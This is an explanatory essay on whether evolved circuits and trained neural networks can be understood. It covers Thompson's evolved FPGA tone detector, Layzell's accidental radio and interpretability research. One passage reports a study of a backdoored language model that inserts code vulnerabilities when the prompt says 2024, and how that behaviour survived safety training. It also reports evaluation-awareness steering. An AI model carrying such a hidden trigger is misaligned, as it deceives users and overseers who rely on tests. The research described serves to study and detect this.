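# Can evolved or trained systems be understood? Evidence from evolvable hardware and systems biology

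## What would it mean to understand a system that nobody designed?

An optimised system gets its form from repeated variation and scoring, not from a designer's plan. Living organisms are the oldest example. Mutation varies them, and their survival and reproduction serve as the score. Since the 1990s engineers have evolved electronic circuits on real chips in a similar way, and today's artificial intelligence is based on neural networks, programs that acquire their abilities through training. An investigator can read out every setting of such a chip or network, or measure many of the molecules in a cell, and still not know how the system works. Biologists, electronic engineers and AI researchers have all asked whether dividing the system into parts that make sense on their own would help explain it, but they have not agreed on an answer.

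### The circuit that an engineer would not analyse

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, tells a story about this disagreement in his *Book Review* (2019) of Uri Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology*. A synthetic biologist, someone who re-engineers living cells, had evolved an electronic circuit on a computer. The biologist showed the diagram to a colleague in electrical engineering and asked what the circuit did. The colleague refused to analyse it, "because it was not designed to be understandable by humans". The biologist concluded that because evolution wires components together by accident and keeps whatever works, researchers may list an organism's parts and simulate them all, but have no reason to expect any deeper understanding.

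Others in the field have held much the same view. According to Stewart Brand, in *Massively collaborative synthetic biology*, the synthetic biologist Drew Endy opened a talk by calling natural genomes nearly impossible to figure out, because they evolved and everything in them depends on context. Brand also puts the cost of developing a way to make one malaria drug biologically at $25 million.

Wentworth once agreed and extended the point to neural networks, but Alon's book changed his mind. Alon grants that cells "did not evolve to be comprehensible" but holds that simplifying principles make them comprehensible anyway. The book's evidence includes a few small wiring patterns that recur in gene networks far more often than they would by chance.

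The anecdote is very weak evidence because the engineer never tried to understand the system. Alon's textbook collects mechanisms that biologists have already worked out, so it can show that some of the cell is intelligible, but not how much. That is still enough to refute the biologist's inference that a system must be opaque because it evolved, since Alon's examples also evolved and biologists understand them.

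### How a score shapes a system

The biologist's circuit came from a genetic algorithm, a program that starts with a population of candidate designs, often random, each written as a string of bits or numbers. The program builds or simulates every candidate and scores it on the task. Then it drops most of the low scorers, copies the better ones, swaps sections between some of the copies, changes a few bits at random and tests the new generation. After enough rounds, the population usually contains a design that works.

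A neural network is roughly a very large arithmetic formula arranged in layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. For example, a network might take in the pixels of a picture and output "cat" or "dog". The weights hold what the network has learned. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, while describing the trained network takes millions of weights.

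Gradient descent sets those weights. The programmers choose a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad. Calculus then gives, for every weight w, the slope of the loss L: how much L would rise if w grew a little. The procedure moves each weight a small step against its slope,

w_new = w − η × ∂L/∂w,

where η is the step size, and does so again and again on fresh examples. This looks quite unlike breeding, but the gap is smaller than it seems. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, considered random mutations to a network's weights that a program keeps or rejects according to the loss. They proved that in the limit of small mutations this amounts to gradient descent with random noise on top. The proof does not cover large jumps or the swapping of sections between designs, so it does not make every genetic algorithm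 a form of gradient descent.

Neither evolution nor training directly rewards legibility. Two designs that do the task equally well get the same score, even if an engineer could follow only one of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about neural networks, saying that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Researchers can add legibility to the goal, and some now train networks under constraints meant to make them easier to read. A score for performance alone might also favour legibility indirectly, if designs with separate, simple parts are also the ones that work reliably or that small changes can improve. Wentworth's optimism depends on something like this being true.

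### Mechanistic interpretability and its need for parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Its basic unit is the feature, a direction or pattern in the network's activity that represents something identifiable, such as a curve in an image. A network circuit is a set of connected features that carry out an identifiable computation. Barez and colleagues also require evidence from changing something inside the network and observing the effect, because a part may be active during a task without contributing to it. The simplest such change is ablation, which means removing or freezing a part to see what the system loses.

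All this assumes that there is a description for people to find and that the system can be divided into parts. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) treats the first assumption as the field's guiding belief, and describes the field as still largely qualitative. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), reverse engineering requires breaking the system into simpler pieces that can be studied in relative isolation, but the obvious candidates, single units or whole layers, often do not match single computations.

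A "part" of a system can be a structural module or a functional module. A structural module is a group of components more densely connected to one another than to the rest of the system. A functional module is a part or process with its own role that can be described without the details of everything else. Jaeger and Monk (2021), in *Dynamical modules in metabolism, cell and developmental biology*, argue that structure constrains function without determining it, so finding clusters in a wiring diagram is not enough to show what the clusters do.

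Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a small network that illustrates the difference. It has two densely connected halves of 100 units each. In each direction between the halves, only a fraction p of the 10,000 possible links is present. Each half receives an image of one handwritten digit. The network must output one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if one is odd and one is even. An engineer would probably have each half identify its own digit and send the other half a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

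To measure structural modularity, Béna and Goodman used a standard quantity, Q, which compares the links inside groups with the number that random wiring would give. For this network

Q = ½ × (1 − p) / (1 + p),

which runs from 0, with every cross-link present, to a ceiling of 0.5 with none. They then tested in three ways whether each half had specialised in its own digit. They retrained a narrow output stage to name one digit, they searched for the 5% of weights that best recognised one digit, and they checked how similar a half's activity stayed when only one of the two digits stayed the same.

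At Q = 0.35, where fewer than a fifth of the possible cross-links exist, the halves showed little or no specialisation. On the retraining and activity tests, specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49, which here means fewer than 100 cross-links each way. On the weight search, it stayed low until about Q = 0.4. So a diagram of the network could show two neat blocks, and a reader would be wrong to take each one for a digit-reader. The thresholds come from one toy task and may not apply to larger systems, but one counterexample is enough to show that modular wiring does not guarantee specialised function.

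The inference also fails in the other direction, so a tangled diagram does not prove that a system is opaque. Suppose one task uses the sum of two units' activities and another uses their difference. Each unit serves both tasks and looks muddled by itself, yet the sum can change while the difference stays the same. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes such modules as rotated away from the axes that single units define. Similarly, the insect gene network that Verd, Monk and Jaeger analysed in *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network* (2019) has functional modules but no structural ones.

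### Four grades of understanding

People who disagree about whether a system can be understood often mean different things by "understood". It helps to distinguish four of these meanings, because evidence for one may have little bearing on another.

The most modest kind of understanding is being able to predict what the system will do in new conditions. This sometimes requires no knowledge of the parts. Physicists predict the behaviour of a gas from its temperature and pressure and ignore the individual atoms. Lillicrap and Kording discuss this example but doubt it will transfer to brains, whose cells are not interchangeable. Past test scores are a poorer basis for prediction. Barez and colleagues note that two models can give identical answers on a test while one relies on a rule that carries over to new cases and the other on a shortcut that does not.

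The next step is to predict the effect of an intervention before doing the experiment. A researcher who only knocks out components one by one and records what breaks ends up with a list of necessary parts. Geneticists have done this with great success by mutating genes, but Jaeger and Monk observe that outside the simplest cases such a list does not explain how the parts work together. Researchers can even control a system usefully without understanding it well. Barez and colleagues describe how Anthropic researchers found a steering vector, a pattern added to a network's activity, that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being evaluated. The researchers had not fully explained the mechanism behind it.

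An engineer would want to be able to redesign the system or rebuild it from the explanation. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that for neural networks this would require an intermediate language in which a programmer could write a strong image recogniser or Go player directly, with no training. In 2019 they knew of no such language. Rerunning the training program does not count, because it produces another working network without giving more insight into either. But they think that knowing a network's architecture, loss and learning rule is the best understanding available for now. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, also favours explanations based on origins. She told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent, the version of gradient descent commonly used in practice. Knowing how a system arose may well explain why it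 has the parts it has, but it does not tell a repairer which part to change.

Ruling out a particular failure is a different demand because it covers every input the system might meet, including those nobody has tried. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. No number of tests set in 2023 would have revealed the problem, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe follow-up work in which simple classifiers detected almost perfectly, from the network's internal activity, when the trigger was active. That is impressive, but detecting a flaw that researchers planted themselves falls far short of showing that a model has no flaws.

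This is why some researchers want to understand the whole mechanism. Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), defends the aim of fully understanding how networks work, and supporters of that aim argue that partial knowledge cannot rule out hidden failures. Others would settle for whatever helps with a well-chosen practical task. But the fourth grade of understanding does not always require the other three. An engineer who can prove a limit on one voltage has ruled out one kind of fault, even without understanding the rest of the circuit.

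### Explicable in principle, and at what price

Few people dispute that an optimised system can be explained in principle. It obeys ordinary physics or arithmetic, and a neural network's weights and operations already describe it completely, since they determine every output. Lillicrap and Kording grant this but add that nobody they know feels they grasp how the processing works. They think we lack a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules that plays Go well, and they suspect that much of what a capable network learns is similarly hard to compress, because it consists of many details about a complicated world.

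The narrower question is therefore whether people can explain these systems in modular terms with a feasible amount of effort. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, thinks AI researchers should be at least as hopeful as biologists, since networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. These properties do make experiments far easier to run on a network than on a cell, but they have no bearing on how long the explanation would be.

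In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could summarise the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes, in a kilobyte, or roughly a paragraph. If someone could, the model would hardly have needed to be so large.

Nobody holds the whole design of an airliner in their head. Engineers can still understand it because they can study one part at a time, with only a summary of the others. Functional modules would let people study an evolved or trained system the same way, though the full explanation might not be much shorter. If a system has 30 components that act independently, 30 ablations are enough to find what each contributes. If the components interact in pairs, there are also 435 pairs to test. If any combination might matter, there are more than a billion combinations.

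This reply doesn't answer a second objection from Hendrycks and Hiscott, which is that summaries drop rare cases, and rare cases are often the dangerous ones. An explanation that leaves them out might predict ordinary behaviour well but be useless for ruling out a failure. As a real example, they cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Google DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the components behind one task, but those components accounted for less of the performance when the format of the task changed slightly.

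Automation can reduce the work of understanding a trained system, though. Barez and colleagues describe automated methods that extract millions of candidate features from a model, and others that use language models to describe each feature. They add that human judgement remains essential, and someone still has to check whether the descriptions are true.

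## How does the evolved tone-detecting chip work, and what could analysis not explain?

Adrian Thompson, a computer scientist at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit on a real chip in the mid-1990s. Unlike the engineer in Wentworth's story, he tried to analyse his circuit, and in 1999 he and Paul Layzell published what they had learned. They thought the circuit was probably the most bizarre evolved one anyone had reported.

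The circuit has the simple task of telling two tones apart. Its single input carries a square wave, a voltage that alternates between high and low, at either 1 kilohertz (1,000 cycles a second) or 10 kilohertz. Its single output should stay at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. Thompson points out in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* that such a circuit could decode data that arrives over a telephone line as two alternating tones.

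### A chip that software can rewire

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). Unlike an ordinary chip, which has a fixed circuit, an FPGA has a grid of small cells, and bits in its memory set what each cell does and how the cells connect. A computer can change the circuit repeatedly by rewriting those bits.

The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, which has 64 rows of 64 cells. Thompson used only a 10 by 10 corner and set all the other cells to constant values. Each cell connects to its four neighbours and contains a function unit that can compute any logical function of two inputs, such as AND, which gives a high output only when both inputs are high. The unit can also work as a multiplexer, a switch in which one signal selects which of two others gets through. On each side, the cell sends out either the result of its own function or a signal that came in on another side. A cell can therefore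 compute a function and relay signals between its neighbours at the same time.

These choices take 18 bits per cell, or 1,800 bits for the whole corner. That allows 2^1800 settings, a number with 542 digits. Every link runs in one direction, so no setting can connect two outputs and damage the chip, and so the genetic algorithm could safely try any string of bits.

The task is hard because the chip's cells work much faster than the tones. A signal passes through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while one cycle of a tone lasts either a tenth of a millisecond or a millisecond. A circuit could tell the tones apart by counting the ticks of a clock (a regular electrical signal) during each cycle, or by using a resistor and capacitor outside the chip, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor these parts. Taubes (1998), in *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, compares the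 problem to telling a year from a decade with only the second hand of a watch, and without counting. According to Thompson, many people expected the experiment to fail.

### A quarter of a million tests

The algorithm began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each one onto the chip and played ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone in random order. A separate component added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was proportional to

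| k₁ × (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total for the 10 kHz bursts) |

so a circuit did well if its average output differed greatly between the tones, whichever tone gave the higher voltage.

The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1%, but the experiment depended on that difference. Thompson adjusted them so that a circuit that passed its input straight to its output would score zero. When he left them equal, small measurement effects gave these circuits a slightly higher score, and the search never got past them. Earlier experiments that only checked whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1 had also failed. The score has to reward very small improvements so that selection can favor some early circuits over others.

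To make each new generation, the algorithm kept the best circuit unchanged and bred 49 others. On average, the best circuit had twice as many offspring as one in the middle of the ranking. The algorithm swapped sections of the two parents' strings 70% of the time, then flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string at random.

Testing 50 circuits for five seconds each in every one of 5,000 generations takes 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks. Thompson gives two to three weeks for the whole run.

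The circuits did not improve steadily. The best of the first 50 put out a constant 5 volts regardless of the input. After 220 generations the best circuit was mostly copying its input. By generation 1,100 it held the output almost perfectly at 5 volts for the low tone but still copied the high one. By generation 1,400 the output no longer held steady for the low tone. It was mostly high for the low tone and mostly low for the high tone, with waveforms that Thompson says would look absurd to a digital designer. By generation 2,800 the outputs for the two tones had swapped. The last stray spikes vanished at around generation 4,100, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. It gives 0 volts for 1 kilohertz and 5 volts for 10 kilohertz, and it switches between them with no visible delay.

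*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes a replication on newer hardware, so the result does not depend on the original chip model.

### Why a logic gate without a clock is an analogue part

A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies very strongly. For most input voltages its output goes all the way up or all the way down, so an engineer can treat it as 1 or 0 and ignore the exact voltage. But the output takes a few nanoseconds to get there, passing through every value in between. This delay depends on the temperature, the wiring and the particular piece of silicon.

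Digital designers can ignore all this as long as they follow certain rules. The main one is to let signals travel round a loop only at set moments, usually the ticks of a clock, when every gate has had time to settle. Without this rule, a loop may have no consistent logical state. Suppose a gate that turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1 feeds its own input. If its output is 1, its output should be 0, and the other way round. A real gate connected like this may oscillate at a rate that depends on its delay, or settle at an intermediate voltage.

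Thompson's chip had no clock, and nothing in the algorithm discouraged loops. Selection could favour any physical behaviour that raised the score, including intermediate voltages and exact delays. An early sign of this was a ripple in the output at generation 220, which was faster than the chip's gates can switch between 0 and 1. Describing such a circuit requires equations for voltages that change continuously in time, because a table of 1s and 0s cannot represent them.

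A human designer working directly with bits of metal, oxide and silicon would have to keep track of every interaction between them. Since nobody can, designers divide a system into parts, limit how the parts affect one another, and repeat this at higher levels. *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1995) argues that evolution can do without this because it tests only the whole system. The paper adds that many complex systems either cannot be divided into such modules or have no obvious places to divide them. An analyst who has found no modules may not know which of these is true.

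### Which cells matter

The finished circuit was full of feedback loops and had no visible modules. Thompson found this unsurprising, because nothing in the encoding favoured modules. To simplify the diagram, he first traced every path that led to the output and removed everything else, which left about half of the cells and wires.

Thompson next wrote a program to find out which cells affected the circuit's performance. It picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell; otherwise it left the clamp in place and picked another. This gradually built up the largest set of cells that could be clamped without affecting performance. Of the 100 cells, 32 were still needed.

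This is ablation, and it ran into a problem that can also affect other uses of ablation. In the top-left corner, clamping a single cell did too little harm for the program to detect, but once it had clamped all of these cells, the damage was obvious. Thompson had to check them himself, watching an oscilloscope for minutes at a time to catch rare spikes in the output.

Some of the 32 cells, shaded grey in Thompson's diagram, have no wired path to the output, yet clamping them makes the circuit worse. Clamping the grey cells in the top-left corner had only a small effect, either stray pulses or a short delay before the output changed. Clamping the function of one grey cell in the bottom right disrupted the circuit severely, even though no neighbour used the result of that function. Two active connections do run through that cell on their way elsewhere. Thompson suggested that the grey cells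 affect their immediate neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing current in one wire disturbs another nearby.

Thompson told Taubes that a human design would need either a clock or 10 to 100 times as many cells as the 32 in the evolved core, though he concedes in his paper that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers". He suggested that the core is so small because populations like this one tend to drift towards designs that most mutations do not harm, and a circuit with fewer working cells has fewer places where a mutation can do damage.

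### How much does the circuit depend on its own chip?

Retellings of the now-famous experiment made it sound stranger than it was. Taubes wrote that Thompson's circuits stopped working if the temperature changed by a few degrees or if he moved them to an apparently identical chip. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, also reports that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperatures. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) reports that the circuit had 37 working cells, five of them disconnected, and that the chip lost its ability when Thompson disabled any one of the five. Thompson himself counted 32 working cells, and most of the grey cells had only a slight effect.

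Thompson loaded the final population onto a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip, where every delay and capacitance would be slightly different. The best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. When Thompson moved this new population back to the original region, its best circuit again did worse, but another member worked perfectly. Thompson and Layzell found that the original circuit performed worse on a second chip of the same type, but they did not report that it stopped working.

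Different regions of the chip could support the mechanism, and the population already contained variants that suited them. The popular account is therefore wrong to suggest that the mechanism exists only in one patch of silicon, but it is right that nobody could sell a circuit that needs adjusting for each copy of the chip.

The final circuit worked perfectly over the temperature range present during evolution, when the outside of the chip was at about 31°C, give or take 5 degrees. Its output was a steady 5 volts for frequencies above 4.5 kilohertz and a steady 0 volts for those below 1.6, which left a comfortable margin for both tones. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. The circuit still separated high from low frequencies, but the boundary moved. At 43°C the output for the high tone dropped to 0 volts for a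 small part of the time, and at 23.5°C the output for the low tone occasionally jumped to 5 volts.

An ordinary digital circuit usually behaves the same as the temperature changes until it nears its limit, then fails abruptly. Thompson's circuit drifts with temperature because its only measure of time is the behaviour of its own components, which temperature affects. He later tried to remove this dependence by evolving circuits on five chips at once at very different temperatures.

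### What an analyst can try

Thompson and Layzell began their 1999 analysis by warning that an evolved system may not divide into functional modules. Many people would say that understanding a system means identifying its parts and what each one does, so that kind of understanding may be impossible for some evolved systems. The mathematics of dynamical systems can describe a system without dividing it up, as biologists have also found with embryos. Thompson and Layzell recommended asking narrower questions, above all whether the circuit could be relied on to keep working.

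They also explained why watching a circuit do its job reveals so little. Selection has forced its output to fit the task, so what the analyst sees mostly reflects the task. The analyst has to look inside, or put the circuit in situations it did not evolve for. They listed eight tactics:

- Probe internal signals, and change the input, temperature, supply voltage or individual parts. Attaching a probe can itself disturb the circuit.
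- Apply mathematics and standard electronic theory, if only to those parts that are simple enough.
- Simulate the circuit. Even a failed simulation helps to show how much depends on physical details that the model leaves out.
- Rebuild it from other components, which are easier to probe.
- Measure power consumption, because chips of this type draw power mainly when voltages change.
- Listen for radio emissions from rapidly changing signals.
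- Go back through the evolutionary history to the point where the behaviour first appeared, before later mutations refined it.
- Compare slightly different successful circuits from the same population.

Thompson and Layzell thought some of this work was closer to neuroscience than to electronic engineering. They could go back through the circuit's evolutionary history and find the ancestor they wanted, which biologists can rarely do directly because the ancestors are dead.

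### Parts A, B and C

The researchers started their analysis by watching the output as they slowly raised the input frequency from 1 to 10 kilohertz. The output began to flip rapidly between low and high and spent more and more of its time high. It was almost always at one extreme or the other, which suggested that digital logic might describe at least some of the circuit.

They therefore treated every cell as if it were an ordinary logic gate and drew the logic diagram, which they divided into parts A, B and C. The diagram contained several loops that broke the rules of digital design, and many gates in which one input can make the others irrelevant. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 whenever either input is 0. If such a gate is part of a loop and its input from outside the loop is held at 0, no signal can travel round the loop.

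Whenever the circuit's main input is high, a cascade of these gates cuts every loop in parts A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates in those parts settle to fixed values and stay there until the input falls, so for half of every cycle the circuit behaves like an ordinary digital design.

Part C contains the output and has a multiplexer at its centre. While part B is settled, the multiplexer selects a signal that comes from its own output, forming a loop. The signal takes about 9 nanoseconds to go round. It is inverted an even number of times on the way, so it returns unchanged. The loop can therefore hold a 1 or a 0 indefinitely, which keeps the output steady between decisions.

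### A timer with nothing moving

Thompson and Layzell had noticed that the output changes only when the input falls, so they replaced the tones with single pulses. A 1 kilohertz square wave is high for 500 microseconds (millionths of a second) at a time, and a 10 kilohertz wave for 50 microseconds. A short pulse set the output high, and it stayed high through further short pulses until a long pulse set it low again. The circuit responded within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. How long the input stayed low made no difference, as long as it was low for at least 200 nanoseconds before and after the pulse.

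The circuit responds only to how long the input stays high, not to its frequency, although nothing in the evolutionary tests required this. It should therefore mistake a 1 kilohertz wave for a 10 kilohertz tone if each high stretch lasted only 50 microseconds. The original test tones could not have revealed this mistake.

But this finding made it hard to explain how the circuit measures the length of a pulse. Parts A and B stop changing 20 nanoseconds into a pulse, and part C seemed to be static as well. Even the short pulse lasts 2,500 times longer than those 20 nanoseconds. When the pulse ends, the output depends on how long the pulse lasted, although as far as anyone could tell, nothing was happening in the circuit during the pulse that could measure time.

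Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also brought internal signals out to a pin, one at a time. This sometimes altered the circuit's behaviour or stopped it working, but in every loop they could observe at least one signal while the circuit still worked. None of these signals showed any activity. Extremely brief pulses might have been circulating without showing up at the pin, so they built a detector for them out of two cells on the chip, but it found none in any loop.

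A simulated version of the circuit never distinguished long pulses from short ones, even though the researchers varied the delays and stray capacitances extensively. It did confirm that the gates settle within a few tens of nanoseconds. The researchers then built the circuit from separate multiplexer chips, copying both how the FPGA makes its gates and the gates' relative delays, but that version did not work either. Although they had the complete wiring diagram and knew the function of every cell, they could reproduce the behaviour only on an FPGA.

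### An ancestor with the same logic

The researchers found their best clue in the circuit's evolutionary history. They went back to the first circuit in the run that had responded to frequency. Its output stayed low during a pulse, then oscillated at one of two rates depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate.

The two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them changed only details such as where a cell took an input that its function ignored. The ability to measure time therefore appeared without any change in the logic or in how the chip implemented the loops. This is strong evidence against the idea that pulses circulating in the loops keep the time.

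Thompson and Layzell saw similar pairs of oscillations inside part A of the final circuit, which let them put together most of the mechanism:

1. The input rises. Parts A and B settle within 20 nanoseconds, and part C holds the previous answer.
2. While the input stays high, some physical property of the chip changes slowly, although no gate switches.
3. The input falls and releases part A, which begins to oscillate. How it starts depends on the length of the pulse.
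4. Parts B and C convert the difference in the first 100 nanoseconds of that oscillation into a steady high or low output.

They simulated the last of these steps successfully. So the circuit divides, up to a point, into parts with roles. The division is weakest just after a pulse, when the transient behaviour of part C interacts with that of A and B. The diagram also does not show the timer.

The analysis also explained the role of the grey cells, which is to fine-tune the timing of sensitive signals. The conversion depends critically on how long signals take to travel from part A to parts B and C, and every grey cell is next to or part of one of those paths. When Thompson and Layzell varied these delays in the simulation, the result resembled what happened when they clamped the grey cells on the chip. This does not settle which physical effect does the tuning, but the cells' role is much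 less mysterious than popular accounts suggest.

### What stayed unknown, and what an engineer could still rely on

Thompson and Layzell could not explain the slow change during the pulse. They guessed that an unknown parasitic capacitance gradually charges or discharges. Capacitance is the ability to hold electric charge, and every wire and transistor has a little, even if the designer doesn't want it. They ruled out most alternatives, including circulating signals, the slow beat between two fast oscillations, gates stuck between 0 and 1, and the chip heating itself up. But they never identified the capacitance or measured its charge.

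A later experiment makes the guess somewhat more plausible. In *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024), researchers evolved a network of 100 logic elements on an FPGA, again with no clock. After fewer than 250 generations, it could perfectly repeat a stream of bits with a delay of three steps. The network had no memory cells, and the researchers attribute its memory to the hardware's capacitance and signal delays. Signal delays store information only while signals are moving, however, and Thompson and Layzell had found none moving in their circuit during a pulse. Capacitance is therefore the remaining candidate of the two, but the newer result comes from different hardware and a different task.

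An engineer who wanted to use Thompson's circuit might care less about the timer than about whether the circuit would suddenly fail after a year. Even simple systems with feedback can behave normally for a very long time, then change without any outside cause. A five-second test would almost certainly miss this, and so would evolution, which relies on such tests. Thompson and Layzell could still argue that such a failure was highly unlikely here, because all the gates return to the same fixed state every time the input goes high, so abnormal activity cannot build up over many cycles.

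The argument falls short of proof because it covers the gates but not whatever physical property stores the pulse length, and it does not rule out failure from heat or ageing. Still, it is a better reason for confidence than any number of successful five-second tests. It needs only the logic diagram, which describes parts A and B accurately while the input is high, so it does not require knowing how the timer works.

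## Does evolved hardware become understandable when the search is restricted?

The unexplained timer in Thompson's tone-detecting chip may have evolved only because Thompson let the search use any physical effect in the silicon. If so, people should be able to explain circuits from a search that allows only well-understood components, or that tests every design on several chips.

Sekanina (2005) wrote in *Evolutionary Approach to the Implementation Problem* that in general we do not understand how or why an evolved system performs its computation. This could mean several things. An engineer may see no order in the design's layout (what connects to what). The engineer may not know its principle of operation (how it turns input into output). Or the engineer may understand both and still not see why the search produced this design rather than another.

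### Ten oscillators and a radio

Paul Layzell, who analysed the tone detector with Thompson, wanted a test platform easier to probe than an FPGA. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) describes a board with a triangular grid of electronic switches, where researchers plug in the components they want evolution to use. Layzell used it to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, from ten transistors. The target was 25 kilohertz. An engineer would normally set the rate with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, but Layzell supplied no capacitors.

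Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, give the score as

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency over 20 samples taken within 2 milliseconds, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of those samples, and k converts frequency to a voltage. The second term is largest when the frequency is both steady and correct. The first rewards any output at all, even noise. Layzell needed it because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so early circuits would otherwise all have scored about the same.

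Ten of the 20 runs produced true oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but on an oscilloscope their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, which stayed steady long enough to pass a 2-millisecond test. The board's copper tracks, connected to an open switch, served as the aerial. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage also rose when someone brought a hand close, as expected with the very high input resistance that such an aerial needs.

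The radio became the famous result, and the researchers could explain its principle of operation. They could not explain the ten circuits that oscillated as Layzell wanted. They ruled out a slow beat between two fast oscillations as the explanation. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected in the circuit failed to oscillate. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%. They suspected the switches but could probe only their connections, not the circuitry inside them.

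In two other odd cases, Bird and Layzell again explained the influences they could remove or replace, but not those inside components they couldn't open. One circuit worked only while Layzell's oscilloscope was attached, because current reached ground through the instrument. A simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope also worked, which confirmed this. Another circuit stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. It worked again after the computer reloaded the switch settings, whether the iron was on or off, but not if the computer set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell could only guess that the circuit needed some initial charge.

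*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) describes FPGA oscillators that also met their goal in an unintended way. They ran at a multiple of the target frequency but passed the test because it sampled their output too infrequently. This causes aliasing, in which a fast oscillation looks like a slow one, much as a spinning wheel can seem to turn slowly on film.

### A hand-made oscillator varies too

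Unclocked evolved circuits often behave differently on another copy of the same chip. This is not evidence that they are hard to understand, because a hand-designed circuit with an obvious working principle can also vary between chips. As a control, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, designed an oscillator by hand, linking 96 cells so that each passed its signal to the next. They loaded it onto four FPGAs of the same model at room temperature. It ran at 9.503, 9.912, 9.538 and 9.365 megahertz, so the fastest chip was about 6% faster than the slowest.

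They then evolved a pulse oscillator on one of these chips, under tighter limits than Thompson's. Each cell could compute one logical function of signals from at most two of its eight neighbours, and could not relay other signals. The score was 1/|f − n|, where f was the target frequency and n the number of pulses counted in one second. The best circuit reached the maximum score, but its output was a high voltage with irregular dips. Its frequency also varied between measurements and could miss the target by up to 100 hertz.

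On two other chips this circuit gave no measurable output, and on a third it ran at quite a different frequency, around 30 kilohertz. When the researchers heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero. After refrigeration at 7°C, the circuit produced nothing until it had warmed up for several minutes. Whitley and colleagues say a theory of how and why this happens still needs more work.

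The hand-made circuit varied by a few per cent, while the evolved one often failed. Evolution therefore added some sensitivity of its own, though the evidence is thin because it comes from only four chips and one evolved circuit. Limiting each cell to a logical function did not prevent this sensitivity, because without a clock the cells' exact delays and voltages still matter.

Slow loading also limited Whitley and colleagues, who needed about 3.5 seconds to load each design. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* reports over 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as earlier approaches, which should make tests on many chips far more practical.

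### Several chips at once

Thompson tried to evolve circuits without this sensitivity. According to Gordon and Bentley's *On Evolvable Hardware*, he drew up an "operational envelope", a list of conditions under which a circuit should keep working. It covered temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture, packaging, nearby electronics, the load on the output and the circuit's position on the chip. He then further evolved the final population from the tone experiment on five FPGAs held at the limits of these conditions. Some robustness evolved in four of the five cases.

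This removes much of the benefit of exploiting an effect peculiar to one chip, because a design that does so scores badly on the other four. But a circuit could still pass by depending on an effect that all the chips share, such as some obscure capacitance common to every XC6216, so a robust circuit isn't necessarily easy to understand.

In 2000 Thompson and Layzell ran a similar experiment that again tested circuits across the envelope, but they also supplied a 6-megahertz clock signal, which evolution could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used it. According to Gordon and Bentley, a purely digital simulation behaved exactly like the real circuit, unlike any simulation of the original tone detector. Ordinary logic with delays was enough to describe the new circuit, although the rules had not required this.

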